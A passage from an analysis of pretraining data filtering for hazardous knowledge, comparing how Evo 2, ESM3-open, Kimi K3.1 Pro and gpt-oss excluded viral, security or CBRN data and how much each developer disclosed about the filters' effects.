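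The contrast with the protein models fits this account. Without the viral data, they kept 36% of the improvement from growing larger, while K3.1 Pro kept about 83% of the improvement from further training. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, a model can't deduce much about an unfamiliar family of viruses from other proteins, while a good programmer can work out a great deal about breaking software. A category of data probably specifies a body of facts better than it specifies a skill that draws on many subjects.

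### gpt-oss and a filter without a description

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. The card doesn't give the definition of a hazard, the share of documents removed or the filters' error rates.

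Reusing a filter saves work but also carries over any omissions. The filter reflects what OpenAI considered dangerous when it built GPT-4o, whose other safeguards could catch what the filter missed.

To study worst-case risks, OpenAI trained the finished gpt-oss further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The further-trained model was weaker than OpenAI's o3 in both fields, and o3 was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open models.

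This is useful evidence about whether the model was safe to release, but it reveals little about the filter's effect. Without a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, we can't tell whether the biology scores were low because of the filter or because the model was less capable than o3 in general. The model could also browse the web during the biology tests, so it could look up facts it had never learned. The cybersecurity scores don't measure the filter's effect either, because the filter targeted CBRN hazards.

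The developers have thus disclosed quite different things about their exclusions.

| Model | What the developer left out | How it identified the data | Effect compared with an unfiltered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Biological classification | Unknown |
| ESM3-open | A large set of viral proteins | Mainly biological classification | Much worse on viral proteins, little change elsewhere |
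| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security-related data in later training | Not reported | 81.0% instead of 90.5% on an in-house hacking test |
| gpt-oss | Text on CBRN hazards, especially biosecurity | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Not reported |

The biology developers could say what they left out at little risk, since attackers already know that some viruses infect animals. This let other researchers rebuild similar filters, widen and narrow them, and find out which families each one affected. Moonshot and OpenAI may have good reasons to keep a word list or a classifier private, but publishing the share of data removed and the filter's accuracy on a sample would reveal very little to an attacker. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether an ability the model still has came from gaps in the filter or from data the developer chose to keep.
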